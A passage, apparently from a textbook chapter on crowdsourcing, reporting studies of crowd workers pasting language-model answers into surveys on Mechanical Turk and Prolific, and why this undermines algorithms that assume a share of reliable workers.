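Language models have made unreliable majorities more likely, because a worker can now paste a plausible answer to almost any question. Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) measured this in July and August 2025 with 250 participants, who answered questions about drones and privacy while the survey page recorded their typing, copying and pasting. Xu and Malkin flagged people who copied survey text and pasted text from elsewhere, pasted at least once for every open-ended question, or admitted using a language model.

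In the same five-minute survey, 4 of 50 participants on Prolific, a platform designed for academic research, and 41 of 49 on Amazon Mechanical Turk were flagged for suspected model use. If all the flagged participants were unreliable, the fraction of reliable participants on Mechanical Turk, α, was about 0.16. This estimate is rough because nobody knows who really used a model, and some participants may have used one just to improve their grammar. However, 20 of the 49 Mechanical Turk participants had closely related network addresses, which may mean that some of them were working together.

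The flagged answers were more alike in meaning, with an average similarity of 0.54 on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.35 for the other answers. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 flagged participants named a scientist (six chose Alan Turing), compared with one of the other 153. People who have never met can therefore give matching answers because they use the same few models, and an agreement score would probably reward them for matching.

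Xu and Malkin cite earlier estimates that are mostly well below one half, including 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers on a summarising task. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) compared seven survey studies and found a significantly higher share of AI-generated answers in those conducted after 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. The extreme figure may be specific to Mechanical Turk, but many researchers have relied on that platform. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 155 researchers and found that 47% of those with crowdsourcing experience had used Mechanical Turk. Nine of the 155 admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

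Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced the estimated use of language models to somewhere above 27.5%, but the crowd was still unreliable. With pasting blocked, about 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question or "traffic jam" to one about data policies.

The algorithms in this section would have trouble with such a crowd because they need answers that the requester can check, and a survey of opinions has none. Rating and labelling tasks have such answers, but the accuracy required of reliable workers is still a problem. At α = 0.16, Zeng and Shen require them to be wrong less than 1% of the time. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 9% of the participants who were not flagged got a simple reading comprehension question wrong.
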